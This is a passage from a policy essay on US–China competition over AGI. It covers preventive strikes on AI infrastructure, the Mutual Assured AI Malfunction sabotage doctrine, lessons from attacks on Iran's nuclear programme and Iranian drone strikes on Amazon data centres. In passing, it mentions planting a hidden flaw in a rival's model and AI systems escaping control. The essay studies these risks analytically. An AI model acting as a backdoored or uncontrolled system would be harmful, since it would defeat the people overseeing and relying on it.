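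He doubts that China would even want to attack. Beijing might let American companies build AGI first and then copy their work, hoping to put it to better use. Destroying the laboratories would then be counterproductive, because China would gain more by spying on them. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Copying is a plausible strategy for a close follower, but it would lose its appeal if Chinese leaders came to believe that the first country to reach AGI could shut everyone else out.

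A country that fears an attack on its AI industry can protect the industry so well that an attack would achieve little, threaten to retaliate, or offer its rival benefits that depend on peace, such as joint research. Mueller expects governments to combine these approaches, but they can undermine one another. For example, some strategists would leave data centres exposed to reassure a rival, which would make the centres harder to defend.

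The threat of retaliation deters little if the attacker expects to stay hidden. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI industry in return may not be enough either, because a country that is losing the race might happily accept losses on both sides. Mueller therefore worries more about small, deniable attacks than about a planned great war. A small attack can still grow into a large war if the victim discovers who was responsible.

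His advice to whichever country is ahead includes not overselling AGI's military potential while its rival feels insecure. Governments may find that difficult, since AI companies have strong reasons to impress investors and are much more vocal. Import AI argues that policymakers need to understand powerful AI, but that a preventive attack becomes more likely if they are convinced it will transform the balance of power. The best response may be to acknowledge that this effect is uncertain, which is also accurate.

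Mueller has since developed the protective side of his argument. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They do not propose slowing AI progress or trying to win the race.

### Should the United States plan to intervene?

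In RAND's scenario, China attacks, but Americans have discussed doing the same. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 CNAS report by former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, divides the emergence of AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is close to achieving it, only one has it, and both have it.

A country would attack to prevent a rival's monopoly during the phase when the rival was close to AGI, and to preserve its own during the phase when it alone had AGI. Stokes warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. A government might then attack a rival that was still far from AGI, or one that already had it.

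The CNAS report recommends that American officials hold an exercise to explore under what conditions, and how, they might halt a Chinese AGI programme. Although American models are ahead, Stokes thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough, perhaps through its strength in robotics. He thinks the government should consider diplomacy, espionage, cyber operations and, in an extreme case, military strikes on Chinese data centres, possibly before China has AGI. At an online event the following week, he said that agencies should work out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

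If China were about to overtake the United States, an American strike would be an attempt to prevent a monopoly, like China's attack in "Mushroom Cloud Computing". Burdette and Demelash's finding therefore counts against both. Stokes also proposes an alternative to force, preparing to steal or reverse-engineer Chinese AGI if China develops it first.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, objected that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. He said that attacking data centres for what they might do in the future would be "the height of recklessness". Stokes's own analysis largely supports him. The CNAS report argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and the attempt might fail. If that takes years, the country that is behind has time to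 respond, which makes an early strike hard to justify.

The objection is weaker against the exercise itself, which might well convince officials that no acceptable strike exists. But planning in public is risky because Chinese officials can read American recommendations about striking their data centres. By Mueller's reasoning, this may make them more fearful and more inclined to consider striking first.

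### What happens when people play it out

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of "Two Moonshots", a RAND exercise on how American officials might respond to AGI. Participants acted as senior US officials meeting under a simulated National Security Advisor, and had to recommend a course of action to the president.

In the first turn, the participants learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI and asked for government support. The participants had to judge whether each claim was believable before deciding what to do.

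Participants' recommendations depended heavily on their views on first-mover advantage. Those who believed in it favoured a more aggressive response that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. These views also affected how seriously participants considered measures that might help American AI but damage stability between the United States and China. Participants who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or counter China's, while those who worried more about the dangers of AI to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

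This fits the claim by Burdette, Demelash and Mueller that beliefs about AGI drive the risk. It is modest evidence, though, because the participants' existing preferences may have shaped their beliefs. Someone who already favours a hard line on China may find it easier to believe in a lasting first-mover advantage.

The exercises are also short. Rich Girven of RAND reports 52 two-hour runs across nine AGI scenarios, with more than 1,400 player-hours in total, or roughly 13 people a session. Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction. Two hours is long enough for a group to discover that it lacks a way to check a company's claims about AGI, but too short to show how a real government would behave over months of crisis.

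"Two Moonshots" puts every player on the American side, so it can't test whether China would attack. Another role-playing game, Intelligence Rising, has teams for AI companies and for governments such as China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The researchers who run the game write in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) that running it has made them much more concerned about a direct military conflict over AI.

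Those players behave more like the China of RAND's scenario than Burdette and Demelash's ranking would suggest. But the game is built around a race to powerful AI, which encourages players to accept the beliefs that make an attack attractive, and they suffer no harm if they lose a war in the game. The people playing China's leaders are also guessing. They prioritize AI safety in many games, but the researchers can't tell from that whether Beijing would do the same. The game does show that players in a losing position can persuade themselves to attack, but more rounds of play can't establish how often real leaders would do so.

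## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: halting AI by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes keeping the peace through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, any country that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage the attempt. If every country expects this, none should try. The preventive-war studies, by contrast, treat an attack on a rival's AI as a danger to avoid. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

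The main fear is what *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the work of developing better AI. This might turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. A country that controlled the resulting superintelligence might invent weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence. If it lost control of the system, rivals and allies alike would be in danger. Rivals would therefore have reason to stop the project, and no promise of peaceful use would reassure them.

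Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are making both a prediction and a recommendation. They expect frightened governments to sabotage such projects anyway, and they want those governments to organize the threat so that it is less likely to start a war. The threatened measures form an escalation ladder:

1. covert interference with a training run;
2. open cyberattacks;
3. physical attacks on AI infrastructure;
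4. wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting with the mildest measures gives the target several chances to stop and lets the attacker find out whether they are enough. To support this escalation ladder, the proposal recommends talks about which projects would provoke an attack, inspections, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

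### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the victim could still retaliate and destroy the attacker. Under MAIM, the threat is to sabotage an AI project before it succeeds.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND newsletter, objects that this turns nuclear deterrence upside down. The Cold War stayed cold because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to do so. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, go through the features that made nuclear deterrence reliable and find most of them missing or doubtful:

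| | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A missile launch | Gradual progress with no obvious threshold |
| Can the other side see it coming? | Usually, in time to react | Perhaps not, if the work is hidden or spread out |
| Is it clear who attacked? | Yes | Often not |
| Would the threatened response work? | Almost certainly | Unknown, since projects can restart elsewhere |
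| Could the technology escape control? | Very unlikely | Possibly |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the nuclear parallel was only a teaching aid. They ask less of MAIM than of nuclear deterrence, because MAIM has to hold off a dangerous race only for some years, until governments can build something more stable. This is fair, but it also means the long nuclear peace is no evidence that MAIM would work.

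For the threat to work, a rival must be able to detect a dangerous project in time and disable it. Both sides must also have roughly the same idea of what would provoke an attack, and expect any attack to stay limited.

### Seeing a dangerous project in time

Jason Ross Arnold examines the first of these in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but a better algorithm, a new model design or a way to learn from less data may leave no visible trace. China's DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that needed far less infrastructure than competing American models.

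Arnold worries that American analysts might miss a breakthrough of this kind, or might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. Even with good intelligence, false alarms could outnumber correct ones. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that a rival is making a real bid for dominance, and that analysts catch 90 percent of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. The chance of a correct alarm in a given year is then 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5 percent, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.5 percent, so about two alarms in three would be false.

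More spying would help each country measure its rival's progress, but spies can also steal the work, so the rival has a strong reason to hide it or spread false information. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China than for the United States because security at American laboratories is poor. Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate, though many of them publish their models.

Rivals may also have little time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of superintelligence, is less confident. He writes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a recursion might move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond, and that waiting for one to begin means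 reacting at the last possible moment.

Inspections would ease both problems. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to see what its rival is doing and can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see. It could threaten other assets until the rival opened its data centres, but he expects governments to resist that as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer. They suggest that deterrence could begin with the spying both countries already do and develop into formal verification later. That might work if AI advances slowly, but in a fast recursion nobody would have time to negotiate an inspection.

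### Agreeing where the line lies

Hendrycks and Khoja give fully automated AI research as an example of what would justify sabotage. But AI already does some of the research at AI companies, and its share can rise gradually. A country could move toward full automation in small steps, none large enough to justify an attack.

Abecassis adds that developers themselves can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do. A model built to write software will probably also be better at AI research, and engineers can make it more capable after training by giving it new tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

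Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. No country has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never specified which attack would bring what response. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO territory in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The pilots can't be sure what would get them shot down, and this uncertainty makes Russia more careful.

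These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but both involve events that everyone can recognize afterwards, a blackout and a fighter plane on the wrong side of a border. No comparable event marks the day when AI goes from doing 80 percent of a laboratory's research to 90 percent.

Hendrycks and Khoja's last resort is to use mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. This conflicts with their claim that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack. Fear of sabotage may well deter a rival without a known culprit, but a training run that fails for unknown reasons doesn't give that warning. To give it, the attacker has to admit responsibility and risk the retaliation it could avoid by staying hidden.

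Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating computing power in data centres. Both are easier to see and stop. But such a line would prevent all development of advanced AI, along with some of its benefits, whereas MAIM was meant to stop only the most dangerous projects.

### Disabling the project

Frontier AI is vulnerable today. Hendrycks and Khoja note that it depends on data centres worth billions of dollars, which are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting the data centres and the chip supply would take time and money that a company racing its rivals would rather spend on AI.

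Damaging a project is much easier than stopping it, however. Abecassis points out that developers can resume training from a saved copy of a model. Even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian nuclear centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread across many sites with different owners, and operators who noticed an attack could switch off the power. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

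In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. Even physical strikes had not yet stopped development in any game he had seen. Such games are weak evidence about what real saboteurs could do. However, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly concludes that deterrence could hold back the most advanced systems for a while but would probably not halt progress permanently.

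A hypothetical example shows why the difference is so large. Suppose a project needs 24 months of work, and saboteurs strike every six months, destroying two months' progress each time. The project still gains four months' progress every six months and finishes after 34 months. To stop it for good, the saboteurs would have to destroy at least six months' progress in each attack and keep attacking for as long as the rival kept trying.

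Delaney suggests a subtler kind of sabotage. China might plant a hidden flaw in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and American commanders might then refuse to trust the model with military work. A false claim takes almost no effort to make, but it would probably stop working once American engineers had checked the model or trained another.

If sabotage only causes delay, a determined country may proceed anyway. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observed that a country that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is about the worst that sabotage could do to it. Suppose dominance is worth 100 points and a failed attempt loses 5. Trying is better than stopping if the chance of success exceeds 5 ÷ 105, or roughly 5 percent. If rivals also threatened 95 points of damage outside the AI industry, the chance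 would have to exceed 50 percent.

Deterrence theorists call the first kind of threat denial, because it makes the forbidden act likely to fail, and the second punishment. Denial is usually less dangerous. Abecassis thinks sabotage is too weak to stop a rival from building superintelligence, so MAIM would have to rely on punishment, at the top of the escalation ladder, where the risk of war is greatest.

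Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a country that refused to stop. The threat could steer the country away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These effects might make a race slower and somewhat safer, but they would not end it.

### Keeping sabotage limited

A country can also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review as a warning that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Using missiles would be even riskier because, as Delaney notes, the United States probably could not tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional or nuclear warhead until it landed.

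Rehman and his co-authors feared that constant mutual suspicion would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that talks and an agreed escalation ladder would reduce it. Rehman's team also called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the aggressor is the country bidding for total dominance, and that its rivals are defending themselves.

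They are right that the temptation to attack would exist without a doctrine, as the preventive-war studies show. But a doctrine adds dangers. Armed forces would prepare detailed plans and keep the means of attack ready, and a government that had publicly promised to act would find it harder to hold back when the evidence was doubtful. These dangers are serious because false alarms might be common.

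### What better AI hacking changes

AI systems became much better at breaking into computer networks during 2026. This could strengthen MAIM by making the lower steps of the ladder easier and opening them to more countries. But James Fearon, in his chapter of the Perry World House collection, expects a leap in cyberattack to bring one in defence, for example through AI that quickly finds and fixes the weaknesses attackers use. He thinks the overall effect is unclear if both sides have equally good AI.

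MAIM matters most when the two sides are unequal. The country behind would then most need its sabotage to succeed, but the country ahead would have the best AI for protecting its data centres. Attackers may still have the advantage for a time, since they need to find only one weakness while defenders have a lot of old software to repair. In the longer run, better AI probably helps the leader.

*Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Good computer security could therefore make the situation more dangerous by removing the milder threats and leaving the ones most likely to start a war. AI-run attacks may also be harder to trace, which would make them even less useful as warnings.

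A less destructive use of hacking is to steal a rival's model. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay counts this as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But theft would not slow AI development, and it might speed it up.

### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other's progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would make their AI industries and the rest of society harder to damage, by spreading out and protecting data centres, securing infrastructure and preparing to recover from disasters.

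Mazarr bases this on a different forecast, in which superintelligence arrives through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate the other. In the meantime he worries more about terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, or systems getting out of control, and attacking Chinese data centres would do little about either. If he is wrong and a recursion produces a sudden leap, a government might abandon its promise of restraint after the first alarming intelligence report. Mazarr accepts that promises alone could not overcome the distrust between the two governments.

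The most developed alternative is Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy. In Cold War planning, to ride out an attack meant to absorb it and still be able to respond. They draw on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry, and see serious danger in an all-out race driven by belief in a lasting first-mover advantage. They want above all to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many options open as possible for later leaders.

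The strategy's two parts support each other. An AI industry that can better withstand attack gives a rival less reason to attack it, and defences against AI-enabled weapons would make coming second in AI less frightening. For example, an American government that could cope with China's new weapons would feel less pressure to strike Chinese data centres before those weapons appeared.

Mueller's own chapter in the Perry World House collection gives further reasons to prefer protection to threats. Protection works even against a hidden attacker, whom threats of retaliation may not deter. Most protective measures also add little offensive power, so they should frighten a rival less than new missiles would. But they are expensive upfront, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Much of the American AI industry is privately owned, and companies may resist measures that make them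 less efficient.

Supporters of MAIM want almost the opposite. Delaney observes that anyone who hopes MAIM will work should want isolated data centres with less than the best possible security, so that rivals can watch and, if necessary, disrupt them. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a secret, heavily protected race would cause panic. Mueller thinks the American industry has so many duplicate parts and private owners that making it vulnerable on purpose would be physically and politically hard.

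The disagreement is about what a rival fears. Stronger defences around American data centres should not trouble China much if it mainly fears an American military attack. But if it fears what the AI inside will become, those defences take away its last means of stopping the project and give it a reason to attack before they are finished. Resilience looks like the better policy as long as the two countries remain close in AI, because neither then has much reason to fear what the other's AI will become. A large and growing American lead would weaken that case.

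### A halt, repeated delays or a war

Delaney's review estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Chinese intelligence agencies will probably follow American progress closely, which raises the estimate, but Chinese scepticism about language models and the protection that nuclear weapons provide lower it. If China does expect such a loss, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it carries out effective sabotage and, if it does, a 60 percent chance that Washington gives way.

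**0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent**

Delaney's estimates imply a 42 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6) of a slowdown of six months or more, rather than the 25 percent Delaney gives. The first two steps are enough because the review counts sabotage as effective only if it causes a delay of that length. The 25 percent is the chance that the United States also backs down. In the remaining 17 percent, it suffers a serious attack and either races on or fights back. These are one analyst's guesses, and they leave out the outcome that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want, in which fear of sabotage is enough and nobody attacks.

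If governments act on MAIM, repeated delays seem the most likely result. Covert sabotage is fairly easy to begin but very hard to make decisive, and a country that loses a few months' work can start again with better security. For a lasting halt, each side would have to track the other's AI work for years. That would take inspections both governments accepted, which would amount to something close to a treaty, with sabotage as the penalty for breaking it.

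Sabotage is more likely to delay AI than to start a war, but the risk of war would grow as AI improved. Early on, a government whose cyberattack fails can try another. If it later believes that its rival is weeks from superintelligence and its own hackers can no longer get in, it has to choose between a missile strike and accepting defeat.

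## Force used in practice: Iran's nuclear sites and the Gulf data centres

No government has openly attacked a data centre to stop an AI project, but several have attacked nuclear programmes for similar reasons. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer counts only three targeted attacks by then: on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007.

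Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A country that has barely started may find rebuilding too expensive and give up. One that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and the attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent. Syria, which never rebuilt its reactor, fits the first description.

### Iraq in 1981 and 2003

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli jets took less than two minutes to destroy a French-supplied research reactor at Osirak, near Baghdad, that had not yet started operating. The raid became the standard example of a successful preventive strike. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later said it had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years.

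Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, argues that the raid gained very little time. The reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and estimates of its yearly output ranged from about 1 kilogram (the CIA) to 8 (Israel). French technicians worked there every day and would probably have noticed any diversion, and France could then have stopped supplying fuel.

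After the raid, Saddam Hussein freed a leading physicist from prison and put him to work on a secret bomb programme. By Reiter's figures, Iraq's nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors could confirm that Osirak had been destroyed while the secret programme continued elsewhere.

Defenders of the raid reply that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was harder, and that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, agrees that the raid pushed Iraq onto a harder route but finds, from newer Iraqi sources, that it also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Reiter thinks Saddam had already ordered a bomb in 1979, but his source for that order is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whose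 truthfulness other insiders dispute. Braut-Hegghammer's account looks more reliable, and it is more damning because it means Israel helped to create the programme it feared. By 1991 Iraq was within a few years of a bomb, and only the Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped it.

Those inspections revealed how much Iraq had hidden, which made its later denials hard to believe. Iraq had abandoned its nuclear work after 1991, but the United States invaded in 2003 partly because its leaders thought the work had resumed. United Nations inspectors were in the country before the invasion and had reported no sign of a revival, but American officials who expected concealment were not reassured. A government that suspected a secret AI project could make the same mistake more easily, since a better algorithm leaves even less for inspectors to find. The war also shows how far a policy of force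 can go when the first attacks fail to settle the matter. Braut-Hegghammer lists the options after a strike as more strikes, containment or regime change, and calls regime change in Iraq disastrous.

### Stuxnet

The United States and Israel used the Stuxnet worm to damage centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Centrifuges are spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. According to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), President George W. Bush wanted an alternative to relying on diplomacy or supporting an Israeli air strike. The operation took years to prepare.

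Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, out of a peak of 8,692, in late 2009 or early 2010. They considered Stuxnet a plausible but unproven cause. As many as 10 percent of these centrifuges could fail in a normal year. If Stuxnet was the cause, it did about as much damage as ordinary breakdowns would in a bad year.

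In a follow-up that the Iran Times quotes, the same team concluded that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz during 2010 but did not delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that this stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. The delay probably lasted months, though it could have been longer if Iran was running out of materials. Albright's team thought Iran might be able to build only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type, and Iran had already used up about 11,000, including the broken ones. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, doubts that Stuxnet did much harm and suggests that it may even have helped Iran on balance.

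Iran built up its own hacking forces. Aanonsen describes a 2012 attack that destroyed data on more than 35,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, followed by attacks on American banks. Analysts disagree about whether Stuxnet or sanctions prompted the bank attacks. Some writers credit Stuxnet with helping to bring Iran to the talks that produced the 2015 nuclear deal. That is hard to prove, and an interim agreement in November 2013, not the worm, froze parts of the programme. Stuxnet may have been most useful in giving Israel a reason to postpone an air strike.

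Slayton (2017) uses the case in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* to argue that attackers lose some of their advantage when they target physical equipment instead of information networks. An AI project depends on both, so hackers might find it easier to corrupt a model than to break the chips that train it. But its developers could restore the model from a clean copy much faster than Iran could build new centrifuges.

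### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running, according to *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026). The two main plants had held nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025), an American research group that Albright runs. That is about 22 times the number Stuxnet is thought to have broken.

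Estimates of the delay differ widely. The White House says the attack "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The Institute for Science and International Security judges that it effectively destroyed the enrichment programme, which will need a long time to recover. American intelligence agencies estimate a shorter delay of only about six months. Before the strikes they thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards they raised this to between nine months and a year, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026).

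These estimates measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The institute describes the loss of a whole industry, while the intelligence agencies estimate how long Iran would need to make one bomb if it decided to. Iran might manage that with a much smaller operation, because it had already enriched about 440 kilograms of uranium most of the way to weapons grade, and much of it probably survived the strikes that wrecked the machines. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, calculates that 440 kilograms would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

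A second war began on 28 February 2026, and two months later the American estimate of the delay had not changed. The United States had concentrated on conventional military targets. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, told reporters that the uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. The delay could still be longer than estimated, because Israel has also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists. Albright said that know-how "certainly can be destroyed," even though knowledge can't be bombed.

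As far as outsiders can tell, Iran has not built a bomb since the strikes, but they have much less information than before. Until June 2025 the IAEA could visit every nuclear site Iran had declared, and it had no credible evidence of a coordinated weapons programme. On 12 June Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started first. In November 2026 they still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

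Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a July 2025 law and has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. International Business Times' *Iran is Refusing to Engage in Nuclear Talks* (2026) cites a research institute's finding that Iran is building unusually fast at a fortified underground site. In December 2026, Iran's atomic energy chief told students that the industry had never stopped and that giving up enrichment was unacceptable, according to Xinhua's *Iran's nuclear industry never stopped* (2026). An official in his position would say this however severe the damage, but the claim is hard to disprove without inspectors.

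### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, at the start of the second war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon first blamed "objects" that had caused sparks and a fire, then confirmed the drone strikes a day later, as w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* reports. The attacks damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from firefighting ruined more equipment.

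TechRepublic's *AWS Data Centers Hit* (2026) reports that dozens of cloud services were disrupted, and The National (2026) lists businesses, financial institutions and government bodies among the customers affected. Amazon at first expected that restoring power to one group of data centres would take at least a day. It then warned that recovery would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Interruptions continued in the UAE and Bahrain for at least ten days.

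ThaiCERT's *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East* (2026) describes how Amazon repaired its buildings while using software to restore services. A cloud company can move some of its work to undamaged machines, an option Iran did not have when it lost its centrifuges.

The news reports describe disruption to ordinary cloud customers and mention no interrupted training runs. The American military uses Amazon's cloud to run a version of Anthropic's AI model Claude, but has not disclosed whether the attacks affected this. Iranian state media justified the Bahrain strike by saying that such centres supported American military and intelligence work. Iran was not trying to halt AI development, and damaging three sites in the Gulf could hardly have done so, because most of the world's AI chips are in the United States.

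The attacks are therefore weak evidence about what a campaign against AI would achieve. They are better evidence that data centres are easy to damage, since drones disrupted the company's services for more than a week. They also make it harder to dismiss strikes on data centres as unthinkable.

### Nuclear programmes and AI as targets

Some of the differences between the two technologies help an attacker, while others help the defender.

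| | Nuclear weapons programme | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Enriched uranium | Advanced chips |
| Main sites | A few, some deep underground | Many large data centres, mostly above ground |
| What can survive a strike | Hidden uranium and the scientists' knowledge | Copies of models, published research and chips elsewhere |
| Can it be stored out of sight? | Yes, uranium needs no power | Models yes, but working chips need power and cooling |
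| Who else loses from a strike | Mainly people near the site | Anyone who depends on the same computers |

AI development is harder to stop than a nuclear programme because models can be copied. American officials have considered a ground raid to seize Iran's uranium because losing it would set Iran back a long way. A similar raid on an AI company would achieve little if the company kept copies of its models elsewhere, and attackers could never be sure that they had destroyed every copy.

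Training new models is more vulnerable to attack, because chips sitting idle in a tunnel can't train anything. But an attacker would have to keep hitting new data centres. Many of these also serve banks, hospitals and public services, so the political damage to the attacker would grow with every strike.

A short delay would also be worth more to the attacker. Six months is a small setback for a nuclear programme that has run for decades, but it is close to the seven-month lead that Epoch AI estimates American models have over Chinese ones. China might therefore consider an attack worthwhile even if it expected the United States to rebuild. Such an attack would change who was ahead without halting AI development.

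If Iraq is any guide, the country under attack would then spend more on its programme and hide more of it. The United States and China belong at the advanced end of Braut-Hegghammer's scale, where an attack is most likely to speed up a programme. An attack could also end any inspections, as it did in Iran, and make a later agreement harder to reach.

The risk of retaliation is another reason not to expect a repeat of Osirak. Israel and the United States attacked countries without nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both have them. Even Iran, though much weaker than its attackers, responded in 2026 by choking off a shipping route that carries about a fifth of the world's oil.

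## "The Corked Bottle": a treaty that both powers secretly break

Of RAND's eight scenarios, "The Corked Bottle" is the other one that includes a halt in AI development. An AI system malfunctions on a large scale and damages something like a power grid. Frightened governments, including those of the United States and China, sign a treaty that restricts AGI development and opens data centres to international monitors.

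Pavel and colleagues imagine both governments then breaking the treaty by secretly funding work on powerful AI, because the advantage of having it would be so large, although the treaty slows that work considerably. Monitoring is patchy, so each side suspects the other and watches for scientific breakthroughs, or sudden changes in economic growth and infrastructure, that might reveal a secret programme. Both countries explore military uses of AGI but struggle to test whether the systems are safe and reliable. Either could break the treaty openly, or use systems close to AGI in peacetime military operations.

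Because both powers secretly break the treaty, AI development slows in this scenario but never stops, even though the RAND table lists it as halted. RAND's interviewees saw a version in which development really did halt, and the cheating appears only in the final scenario. The cheating fits the interviewees' doubts that international governance of AI was feasible, mainly because national interests clash and the technology moves fast.

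### What the scenario assumes

The warning has to come at the right time. If the accident happens too early, it may be small enough for governments to dismiss as an engineering fault. If it happens too late, AGI may already have spread to more groups than any treaty could cover, the scenario RAND calls "The Wild Frontier".

A well-timed accident could change what governments want. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a set of games and finds that adding shared dangers, such as misuse or AI with the wrong goals, could create conditions for cooperation. But governments would also have to agree on what had happened. A grid failure caused by faulty AI may look much like a cyberattack, and a government that blamed its rival would be unlikely to open its data centres to foreigners.

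AGI also has to remain expensive. The treaty in the scenario keeps AGI away from terrorists and other nonstate groups largely because few of them can afford to build it. Better algorithms would weaken that protection, and the two secret programmes would presumably be looking for them.

Finally, verification has to be good enough to slow both powers but too weak to stop them cheating. The signs of cheating they watch for would come late, because by the time a secret AI had visibly changed a country's economic growth, that country might already have the lead the treaty was supposed to prevent. The signs would also be ambiguous, because AI systems the treaty allowed could make discoveries too.

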